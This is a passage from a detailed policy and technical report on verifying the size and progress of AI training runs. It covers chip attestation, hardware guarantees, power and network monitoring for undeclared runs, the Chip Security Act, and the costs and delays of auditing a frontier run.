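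Fleet Intelligence also collects power, temperature and utilisation readings, which are more relevant to a training run. But a program on the owner's server gathers them, so a verifier would have to trust whoever controls the server. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) acknowledges that a known configuration can't establish which software is running on each machine. NVIDIA has added a tool, created by Google, that lists the AI jobs on a cluster. The tool lists only the types of job it recognises, in parts of the cluster that the operator has opted in. This is useful to an operator tracking its own software, but a dishonest developer could leave jobs out.

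Attestation would be more informative if it also covered the training software. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work on this by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the server's processor and GPU sign a temporary key and a record of the software the machine starts with. The temporary key then signs any code or data the machine loads later. An auditor who receives the complete logs can use the signatures to confirm that the logged software ran on the logged data.

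| Fact | Chip's attestation report | Signed log of all code and data |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine and has approved firmware | Yes | Yes |
| Which training code ran | No | Yes |
| Which data the run used | No | Yes |
| How many FLOP the run used | No | The auditor can calculate it |
| How far the run had progressed on a given date | No | Yes, if the log has reliable dates |
| What other chips were doing | No | No |

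With such a log, an auditor could check a declared run much as they would with a transcript, but with hardware evidence that the work took place on particular machines. The developer could still run other software without the logging, so the log alone can't rule out an undeclared run. Scale was also a problem when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025. NVIDIA's confidential computing then worked within one server but not across several, while Meta had used about 2,000 eight-chip servers to train Llama 3.1 405B. A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), noted that NVIDIA had suggested its next generation would support larger jobs.

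A regulator would need to establish what each type of chip a developer uses will report to outsiders, because Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips may not offer the same report. Amazon's Nitro system, which Petrie and Aarne describe, uses network cards to keep customers' virtual machines apart, which is different from a signed statement by a Trainium chip about its own firmware. Shavit reports that Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD have agreed to adopt Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that protects its keys and checks its firmware. Caliptra gives a chip the basis for attestation, but the company still decides what the chip will report.

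NVIDIA's certificates at least come from a different company than the developers that use its GPUs. But Google designs its own TPUs, so a report signed only with Google's key would be no more independent than Google's statements about its own data centres.

### When the developer owns the chips

Researchers have defeated protections of this kind when they had physical access to the hardware. Such attacks matter less in the usual use of confidential computing, protecting a customer's data from intruders and a cloud company's staff. The cloud company wants its customers' trust, so it has good reason to guard the servers. But a developer that owns its chips and wants to deceive a regulator also controls the building. It can work on the chips for months, practise on spares and decide who sees them. If the developer extracted a chip's secret key, it might be able to sign false reports that would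 pass every check.

Existing chips have limited protection against such an owner. According to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, the H100 reached Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale that had reached Level 4, the highest, from IBM and Private Machines. These devices have enclosures built for cryptographic processors, which their makers would have to adapt to the shape and heat of AI chips. At that time, NVIDIA did not claim that its confidential computing could resist sophisticated physical tampering.

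Shavit relies on inspections instead of expecting the chips to withstand every attack. Most physical attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. A developer that wanted to hide a large run would have to tamper with many chips. If it altered 2% of them, inspecting 150 chips at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, although the inspector would still have to recognise the damage. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also argues that hardware should make tampering evident, as IAEA safeguards do, rather than be held to a standard of absolute protection.

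A national regulator may be able to accept less secure hardware than a rival government could. Petrie and Aarne think a company would struggle to hide from its own government a major effort to break its chips' security. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud company controls physical access to them, which adds protection unless the two companies collude.

### Meters and guarantee processors

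Newer proposals would build verification into the hardware. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated how ready each was for use. He classed meters that count a chip's FLOP as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

The cheapest meter would adapt counters the H100 already has for operations, memory use and power. But NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware. Ansari considers this the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. Another proposal is to spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which would allow a set amount of computation and then require a new licence. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100.

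Petrie and colleagues propose a more general design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned their work. A small, open-source "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, where it could read all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. A secure enclosure would surround both. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. It would also permanently disable the AI chip if its owner or regulators had chosen that option.

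The guarantee processors on all the chips in a run would check a compute claim by recording the work done and exchanging signed messages. They could then combine their records into one statement, such as that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. They could also certify that nobody had ever trained a model above a certain size on a particular set of chips, which neither a transcript nor a proof of one run can establish. This certification would not cover chips outside the set.

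Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build logging and attestation into all the leading chip designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making the total 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the new chips would replace the old ones between late 2028 and early 2033. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and a further four years for wide deployment.

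Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They therefore put much of their effort into add-on modules. One such module could replace the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Traffic between servers passes through the card, which can also read the memory of the AI chips. Amazon already uses its own network cards in some NVIDIA systems, which suggests that a company other than the chip's manufacturer could make the change. But an owner could separate an add-on from the chip more easily than a built-in component, so the add-on would also need a secure enclosure.

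The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention is much simpler than the full design. It takes detailed power measurements from outside the chip and does not read the chip's data directly.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes an add-on that would record fingerprints of the data going in and out of a whole cluster. It would use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory couldn't know which circuit to attack. The paper estimates that 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens per second would send about 40 gigabytes per second to users. Petrie and Aarne say that one modern network card can handle 100 gigabytes per second. A small demonstration would need only a server or rack on each side, and staff would cost far more than equipment. According to the paper, the main challenges at full scale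 would probably be physical security and finding weaknesses before a cheat does.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method they considered. But a verifier would have to trust the manufacturer. Publishing the design would help only if inspectors could confirm that the finished chip matched it, which the paper lists as an unsolved problem. Baker and colleagues expect both built-in and add-on devices to remain vulnerable to circumvention until there is substantial progress on such problems.

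NVIDIA has objected to hardware controls for a different reason. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company's position that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too. This objection applies more strongly to a device that can disable a chip than to one that only signs records. Petrie and colleagues say that a version without enforcement would give governments no new coercive power. But any extra processor that can read a chip's memory would be a target for hackers, so an open design and thorough testing would be necessary with or without enforcement.

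### The Chip Security Act

American politicians have focused on where chips are, mainly to stop smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act would direct the Department of Commerce to require a way to track the location or inventory of exported advanced AI chips. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

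The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act could not become law until the defence bill passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

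On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reported. The software will verify the chips' identity and location for government audits. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as OpenAI used at one site to train Astra. NVIDIA also plans physical checks after delivery, but hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers that don't comply.

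A chip that is where its owner says it is could be training an undeclared model, serving customers or doing nothing. Its location also doesn't identify its user, because Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet. The Department of Commerce announced a separate rule on such remote access in November 2026.

Location records would be more useful as part of Shavit's register, since inspectors have to find a chip before they can examine it. The records could also show that a developer had moved chips to a data centre it hadn't declared. But the Act's tracking requirement applies to chips sent abroad, so it would not help inspectors find chips that American developers use in the United States.

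## Measurements from outside the chip and the search for undeclared runs

A developer that owns its chips may be able to falsify the reports the chips sign, but it can't use the chips without drawing electricity and moving data. A verifier could measure both with its own equipment, by clamping a sensor around a power cable or tapping the network links between servers. The developer still controls what the chips run, so it can try to make training look like another kind of work.

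### Why training and serving leave different traces

Unlike serving customers, training involves a backward pass and a weight update. In Gargiulo and Kulp's test with a current probe, the weight update was the clearest sign of training. During the update, the chip mostly moves data to and from its memory and does little arithmetic, so its power draw briefly dips.

In a large training run, thousands of chips draw high power while they calculate, then lower power while they exchange results. They stay in step because all of them wait for the slowest. According to Kimpson and colleagues, published measurements show that this cycle repeats about once a second and that power drops by about 30% during the exchange. Serving has no such regular cycle. The model reads each prompt in a short burst of heavy arithmetic (prefill), then writes the reply one token at a time (decode), and new requests keep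 joining as others finish.

Network traffic differs even more. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes up a few kilobytes. In training, the chips must combine the weight changes each has calculated, and for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a full set of these changes in 16-bit format takes up about 810 gigabytes. Even after the 500-fold reduction that Seferis and Fist cite, it would take up 1.6 gigabytes.

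Kimpson and colleagues tested in simulation whether a meter on a whole site could follow the beat of a training run. The beat drifts when chips overheat or the network slows down, so their software looks for a slowly changing frequency instead of a fixed one. Of the eight disguises they tested, only extreme variation in the work per step hid much from the meter. Its strongest form hid training in 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a small trial, the disguise also increased the compute the model needed to reach the same loss by 93%.

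Training may be harder to detect at real sites. A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the pulses, and an operator might install one anyway to protect the grid. Some large batches of inference also produce regular pulses. The pulses of a frontier run may also be slower than those Kimpson and colleagues searched for, which had cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. At the pace worked out earlier, Llama 3.1 405B would have taken a training step about every 5.6 seconds. Exchanges within each step might produce faster pulses, and a verifier could also search for slower ones by analysing longer stretches of data.

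### A detector that has never seen training

Most classifiers learn from labelled examples of training, so they may miss training disguised in a way nobody anticipated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) described instead recording a developer's permitted work and flagging anything that looks different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this idea on one NVIDIA H200 GPU running a model with 168 million parameters.

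Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current with a Rogowski coil, a loop that clamps around a cable and senses changes in the current. Some recordings covered the declared work, which was reading prompts, writing replies and idling. Others covered ordinary training, training disguised in five ways, and computing unrelated to AI.

The software divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features that don't depend on the strength of the current. An algorithm called an isolation forest then learned from the declared work alone. It repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a window a high score if a few splits separate it from the rest. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the threshold so that 5% of their windows scored above it. An alarm began only when three of five successive windows scored above the threshold.

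The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training, including training under all five disguises. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid short episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared serving. The detector found all 188 scored episodes, though 47 of them began while an earlier alarm was still on. For the other 141, the median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

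The low false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur on a busy chip, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours. The test included only 28.5 minutes of declared serving. The detector raised no false alarms in that time, but the true rate during serving could still be as high as six an hour. The test day included no declared prompt reading. All 188 episodes used the same disguise, alternating training with serving, so the evidence on the other four disguises comes from recordings that Kimpson made while developing the method.

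None of the disguises was designed to beat this detector. Kimpson also left out the disguise that had worked best in earlier studies, which mixes small LoRA updates with ordinary serving. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected that disguise between 48% and 88% of the time when it hadn't been trained on it. Adding a search for the dip during the weight update raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

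The method would also be hard to scale from one GPU to a frontier cluster. If a verifier put probes on 150 chips, the sample size in the earlier inspection example, and each chip produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would have about 17 to investigate every hour. The developer could see which chips had probes and train on the others. To prevent this, the verifier would have to monitor every chip or keep moving the probes, and Kimpson didn't test whether a recording of permitted work on one chip is valid for another.

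An alarm means that the chip is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. In Kimpson's test, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the GPU ran work unrelated to AI. The method therefore suits a site that serves a few fixed models much better than a research cluster, where engineers start new kinds of jobs every day. It may also miss RL, because the chips generating attempts may not trigger an alarm if the developer has declared that it serves the same model.

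### When the reference recording is wrong

The detector depends on its reference set, which consists of the recordings used to train it on permitted work and those used to set its threshold. Kimpson changed this set in several ways to see how the detector would fail.

| Reference | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Found all 188 episodes | One, while idle |
| Idling missing from all recordings | 164 of 188 episodes began with an alarm already on | On for 99.97% of idle time |
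| Idling used to set the threshold but not to teach the detector | Missed all 188 episodes | None |
| A little training mixed into the threshold recordings | Missed all of one kind of disguised training | No increase |

Kimpson calls the second case a loud failure. The detector is useless, but the constant alarms show the verifier that something is wrong. The last two are silent failures, in which the detector seems to be working because it never raises an alarm. In the last case, 90 seconds of training among 28 minutes of permitted work was enough to cause a silent failure.

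A verifier can test for silent failure by running some training on purpose and checking that the detector flags it. This test would have exposed the detector in the third row, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, but not the one in the fourth row, which still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing disguised training. The verifier therefore needs test cases that resemble permitted work as closely as real disguised training would.

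The verifier also has to make sure that the developer isn't training during the reference recordings, which is the same problem it is trying to solve. Witnessing the recordings in person would help, but one session isn't enough. In a smaller check by Kimpson, a reference from a single day flagged 29% of the same declared serving on other days.

### What power says about the size of a run

An alarm can reveal a hidden run, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a declared run is as large as the developer claims. Total energy is a useful cross-check on an honest developer's figures. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much a dishonest developer could hide from this check.

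Electricity use is hard to convert into a count of operations because operations don't all use the same amount of energy. On an NVIDIA A100, the operations that Kimpson and colleagues measured used from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, about a 25-fold range, mostly because of differences in number format. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because of the values the chip was multiplying. The same amount of electricity could therefore power a run of 10²⁵ operations or one twice that size.

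A developer could also run its declared work cheaply and use the energy it saved for hidden work. Two things limit how much it could hide. It has only so much energy to spare, and the hidden work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, the limits in the A100 example are:

*energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26*

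*time limit = 2 × (1 − h)*

The 0.51 is the energy cost of the cheapest hidden operation, the 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and the 2 accounts for hidden work using an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast. The smaller limit applies, and it is highest when *h* is 0.42, where both limits are about 1.16. A power meter alone therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the chip could have done in the declared format.

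That is a worst case that real schedules may never reach. In a practical test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity behind declared work that used about 22%, without increasing the total energy.

If the verifier re-runs the declared work to measure its energy use, the worst case falls to 34%. If it also assumes that the hidden work resembles the language-model computations that Kimpson and colleagues measured, instead of multiplications by zero, the figure falls to 7.1%. A tighter estimate of idle power lowers it to 5.9%. But all three figures require the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which no method can yet reliably provide. Without it, re-running the work leaves the worst case at about 100%.

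Even 5.9% is a lot of computing at a large site. With 100,000 H100s, 5.9% of peak capacity could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 20 days. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the 5.9% figure for one A100, however, and didn't extend it to a whole facility.

The pulses in a site's power draw could be more useful than its total energy use for checking a run's progress. If a verifier knew that each pulse was one training step, it could count the pulses and multiply by the batch size to estimate the tokens processed. The pulses should also disappear during an announced pause. Both uses are extrapolations from the simulations, which tested only whether a meter could detect training, and both would be hard to apply at a site where several runs overlap.

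### Showing that a data centre only serves a fixed model

A company that has paused training may want to show that its chips are only serving customers. It could do this with network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, describes a design meant for rival governments. Applied to a data centre that serves one fixed model, it would work roughly as follows:

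1. The company commits to the model's weights and the software that runs it.
2. The taps hash the network traffic and send the verifier only the signed hashes. The company keeps the traffic itself.
3. The verifier later chooses some hashes at random, and the company loads the corresponding prompts and replies into an isolated computer.
4. That computer checks the data against the hashes, runs the committed model on the prompts again, and compares the replies.
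5. The verifier receives only a result in an agreed form, such as the number of mismatches.

If the company were serving a model whose weights changed during the pause, the replies would stop matching. But matching replies don't show that the chips did nothing else. The company could use part of their capacity to answer customers and the rest to train. It could also hide training data in the small differences between replies that the verifier has to tolerate, since rounding causes such differences even when the replies are computed honestly.

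*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets demanding targets for dealing with this. Its author would want at least one of three safeguards before being confident that such checks would substantially slow training:

- The chips prove that declared work accounts for more than 95% of their computation or memory.
- The operator wipes the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase the progress of a hidden run.
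- Re-computation of outputs leaves less than 0.01% of their capacity available for hidden messages.

The author knew of no demonstration that met any of these targets.

By the earlier estimate, 100,000 GPUs serving customers would send out 40 gigabytes per second. If the third target's 0.01% applies to that traffic, 4 megabytes per second would remain for hidden messages. At that rate, sending one uncompressed set of weight changes for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than two days, instead of 20 seconds. With 500-fold compression it would take about seven minutes, so the target would slow a hidden run considerably but might not stop it.

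These limits matter only if the chips can't exchange data freely inside the building. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links within each group and outside links that are fast enough for text but too slow for training. At the speed Meta reported, 128 H100s working alone would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. This approach requires physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, but inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

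Chips that generate attempts for RL could still pass. If they run a fixed checkpoint and send the text to another site for training, their outputs will match the committed model. The verifier would have to find out where the text went.

### Six layers of verification and how ready they are

No single measurement is likely to be enough, so Baker and colleagues recommend combining six kinds of evidence. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts, and considered rules on AI workloads that use thousands of chips for several months.

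| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity | The verifier may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and trusted machines re-run declared work | Technical problems remain, and it probably needs separate trusted clusters |
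| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it 88% of the time. But the layers may not be fully independent. For example, a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews.

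Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could start soonest, because they need relatively little preparation. Scher and Thiergart similarly wrote in 2024 that physical inspections could begin immediately, but that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed would take years to develop.

More optimistic estimates depend on what a government would accept as sufficient verification. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspecting equipment and questioning employees would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved run. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks that outsiders can already use confidential computing to verify less sensitive computations on a limited scale, but that verifying highly sensitive ones would require serious investment in data-centre security.

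The 2026 working draft aims for a system that would use existing components, take weeks or months to deploy, and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. The draft also requires guards or cameras to protect the equipment, and a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch is a fault or an attempt to cheat.

The closest thing to a pilot among these efforts is a GPU that Amodo Design has fitted with sensors for researchers to use. Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson all used it for their experiments. It is a laboratory test bed, but a pilot at a developer's data centre would also have to deal with thousands of chips, commercial secrets and an operator with its own interests.

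### Looking for runs that nobody declared

All these measurements require the verifier to know where the chips are. Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared runs into accounting for all the computing at known data centres and making sure there are no hidden ones.

For known sites, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The operator would then account for enough of the chips' time that the unexplained chip-hours would be too few for a prohibited run. Inspectors could locate sites using a register of clusters, based on reports like those the United States briefly required. The register would list only the clusters that owners report, so it would work best alongside a register of individual chips and identity checks on customers who rent them.

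Scher and Thiergart would rather find hidden sites by tracking chips from the factory, as Shavit proposed, than by searching for buildings, because a secret data centre may be difficult to detect. Older or smuggled chips could still be missing from the register.

The chance that someone would notice a hidden site depends partly on its size. A Lawfare article on regulating AI through computing power calls compute detectable because training advanced systems takes tens of thousands of chips. But a run at the EU's threshold needs far fewer. The table shows how many H100s each run would need at the speed Meta reported, and how much power they would draw at 700 watts each, excluding cooling and other equipment.

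| Size of run | Completed in 60 days | Completed in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4,800 chips, 3.4 megawatts | 1,600 chips, 1.1 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 48,000 chips, 34 megawatts | 16,000 chips, 11 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 480,000 chips, 340 megawatts | 160,000 chips, 110 megawatts |

A site drawing hundreds of megawatts would need major power connections and cooling equipment, which would be hard to conceal from the electricity company or satellites. A few megawatts is ordinary for a factory or a small data centre. There is no clear size at which a site becomes noticeable, because that also depends on what else is nearby, whether the site generates its own electricity, and how closely anyone is looking.

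Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six layers. An image may reveal a building that isn't on the register, but it can't show whether chips are installed inside, or whether they are training a model or serving customers. Electricity records have a similar limit, though they could help inspectors choose which buildings to visit.

A developer with 100,000 chips could hide a training run at the EU threshold by using 5% of them. It wouldn't need a secret building, and neither satellite images nor the electricity bill would look unusual. Finding the run would depend on accounting for the chips' time, monitoring the chips directly, or hearing about the run from an employee.

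Splitting a run across several sites weakens all these methods, because each site can then be smaller and harder to tell apart from an ordinary data centre.

Intelligence agencies could look for evidence that doesn't depend on the size of a building, such as chip purchases through shell companies or messages between engineers. They may be able to do this without the other country's permission. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it learned about a site, which makes its findings hard to use in public or to prove to another government. Inspectors could still use a tip to decide where to look, if they have the right to enter.

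## What it would cost to check a run in progress

Suppose a developer plans to use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the EU threshold, to train a model with 2 trillion parameters. The developer has 100,000 H100s, each sustaining 400 trillion FLOP per second, the speed Meta reported. The run takes 145 days and 347 million GPU-hours. If every parameter is active, the short formula gives about 42 trillion training tokens.

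At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs $694 million. The price is the least certain of these inputs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. H100 rents rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August, according to Silicon Data figures reported in the Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The cloud company Nebius set its on-demand price at $4.50 from October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. But Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a median of only $1.60 in November for a group of chips that includes the H100 and some cheaper models. At prices from $1.60 to $4.50, the same run would cost between $556 million and $1.56 billion, and the cost of re-running a given share of it would change in proportion.

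### Re-running part of the run

If the developer saves 10,000 checkpoints, it saves one about every 21 minutes. Repeating one segment takes 34,700 GPU-hours and costs about $69,000. If 10% of the segments in a transcript are false, 29 random checks (0.29% of the run) would probably catch at least one, at a cost of $2.0 million. If only 1% are false, it takes 300 checks (3%), which cost $20.8 million.

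The first check is cheap compared with the $69 million of computing that 10% of the run represents. The second costs three times as much as the $7 million of computing it is meant to detect. A regulator who only wants to know whether the declared total is roughly right has little reason to pay for the second check.

Even the $20.8 million check would probably miss a small amount of forbidden data if it all fell within one segment. The think tank IFP suggests that companies might agree to keep certain dangerous virology research out of training, and verify this. But a collection of virology papers would be far smaller than 1% of this run, which is 420 billion tokens.

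### Storing the checkpoints

At 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint takes up 28 terabytes, and all 10,000 take up 280 petabytes. The 14 bytes are a 16-bit weight, a more precise 32-bit copy of it, and two 32-bit running averages for the optimiser. (The ten-byte figure used earlier for Llama leaves out the 32-bit copy.)

Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 price of $90 for a 2-terabyte drive. At $45 per terabyte, drives for the full set would cost $12.6 million, or 1.8% of the cost of the run. Servers, electricity and backup copies would add to this, and SemiAnalysis reports that demand for AI has since pushed up the price of flash memory. Storing the training data would add little, because at four bytes per token it would take up about as much space as six checkpoints.

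The developer could keep fewer checkpoints, as long as it still sent the verifier a hash of every one.

| What the developer keeps | Storage | Cost of drives | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 checkpoints | 280 petabytes | $12.6 million | Any segment, at any time |
| Every tenth checkpoint | 28 petabytes | $1.3 million | Any segment, after the developer recreates its starting point |
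| The last seven days | 13.5 petabytes | $0.6 million | Recent segments only |
| Both ends of 300 segments the verifier picks | 16.8 petabytes | $0.8 million | Those 300 only |

Keeping only every tenth checkpoint saves money on drives but makes each check more expensive. Before the verifier can repeat a randomly chosen segment, the developer has to repeat an average of 4.5 others to recreate the missing checkpoint, which costs about $310,000. After 36 checks, the developer has spent more on this extra computing than it saved on drives. The recreated checkpoint also has to match the original's hash, so this only works if training is exactly repeatable.

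A verifier who samples segments every week is just as likely to catch a problem if the developer keeps data for only seven days. But if an employee reports in the fourth month that something was wrong in the first, the developer will already have deleted the evidence. The rules would also have to stop the developer from deleting anything the verifier had requested. Otherwise, the developer could delay its answer until the seven days had passed.

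The last option adapts a suggestion that Baker and colleagues made for records of how customers use a model. The verifier picks segments from a list of hashes without seeing the data. The developer then knows which segments nobody will check, but it has already committed to all of them. If one of the 300 segments fails, however, the developer no longer has the segments next to it, so the verifier may be unable to tell a brief chip fault from a long stretch of false training.

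### Staff, equipment and a secure site

Suppose an auditor costs $400,000 a year, including overheads. Six auditors, as many as METR has at Anthropic, would cost $1.2 million for half a year. A team of 24 would cost $4.8 million for the same period.

The best available figure for the cost of sensors and network taps is a target in the working draft for rival governments, which is ideally less than 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware. IFP says that an advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $300,000 for a server with eight chips, the developer's hardware costs $3.75 billion, and 1% of that is $37.5 million. If the sensors and taps last four years, this run's share is $3.7 million.

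The verifier needs its own chips too. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one checkpoint takes at least 350 of them. With 512, the verifier could repeat one segment in just under three days and all 29 in 82 days. To repeat 300 segments before the run ended, it would need 3,000 H100s. IFP cites estimates by the research organisation RAND of $37–50 million for a small, highly secure data centre and $277–345 million for a full-size one. Those estimates are for data centres that run finished models, so one that repeats training could cost more. Different runs could share the data centre. With its cost spread over four years, this run's share would be $3.7–5.0 million for the small one or $27–34 million for the full-size one.

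| Cost in millions of dollars | Documents and logs | Re-running 29 segments | Re-running 300 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Re-running | – | 2.0 | 20.8 |
| Drives for checkpoints | – | 0.6 (last seven days) | 12.6 (all) |
| Share of secure site | – | 3.7–5.0 | 27–34 |
| Share of sensors and taps | – | – | 3.7 |
| Making training exactly repeatable | – | – | 11–57 |
| **Total** | **1.2** | **7.5–8.8** | **80–133** |
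| Share of the run's cost | 0.2% | 1.1–1.3% | 12–19% |

If RAND's figures already include chips, the table counts some of the cost of re-running twice. The cost of making training repeatable is more uncertain. The range is based on the 1.6% to 8.2% slowdown that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured on eight chips. With OPEN-1B's fivefold slowdown, the extra GPU time would cost $2.8 billion and the run would last two years. No developer would accept that, so the most thorough check is practical only if the slowdown stays small at full scale.

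Public budgets are small compared with these sums. Mint's *AI oversight* gives the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as about £66 million, and that of its American equivalent, CAISI, as $10 million. One light check would use most of CAISI's annual budget. In the most thorough check, the developer would bear the cost of the drives and the slowdown, but the verifier would still spend about $60 million.

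### How long the answers take

The example run performs 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so it passes the EU threshold before the end of its third day. If a check takes a week, its result will be out of date, because the run will have grown by about two and a half times that threshold since the check began.

The quickest checks use sensors, which can raise an alarm within seconds, or arithmetic on figures the developer has already submitted. Once 512 chips have loaded a checkpoint's weights, they can score it on a million tokens of the verifier's own text in about 20 seconds. A verifier on site could therefore confirm within hours that a checkpoint is about as good as the developer claims.

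Re-running a segment of training takes days, and a weekly sample usually takes about a week to check. Reconciling job logs with invoices probably takes several weeks, because suppliers tend to bill monthly and someone has to investigate the discrepancies. Some evidence comes only after the run, because auditors sign company accounts once a year and nobody can compare the final model with the last committed checkpoint until the model is released.

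Undeclared runs are harder to catch in progress, because the verifier doesn't know when to start looking. A hidden run at the EU threshold on 5% of the chips takes about two months, so an auditor who reconciled the logs every quarter might find it a month after it finished.

Making the developer pause training until each result is in would cost far more than the check itself. Every idle day wastes $4.8 million of GPU time, so a one-week halt would cost more than re-running 300 segments. In practice, checks have to run alongside training, and the regulator has to decide beforehand which results would justify a halt.

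### What a check gives away

Developers may worry less about the money than about what the verifier learns.

| Check | What the verifier could learn |
|---|---|
| Both compute formulas | Size of the model, amount of data, number of chips and their efficiency |
| Cloud and power records | When training starts, stops and changes pace |
| Job logs | Names and sizes of projects, and which ideas the developer has dropped |
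| Re-running | The weights, code, settings and data for the chosen segment |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Number of layers and approximate size of the model |
| Hashes from network taps | Timing and volume of traffic |

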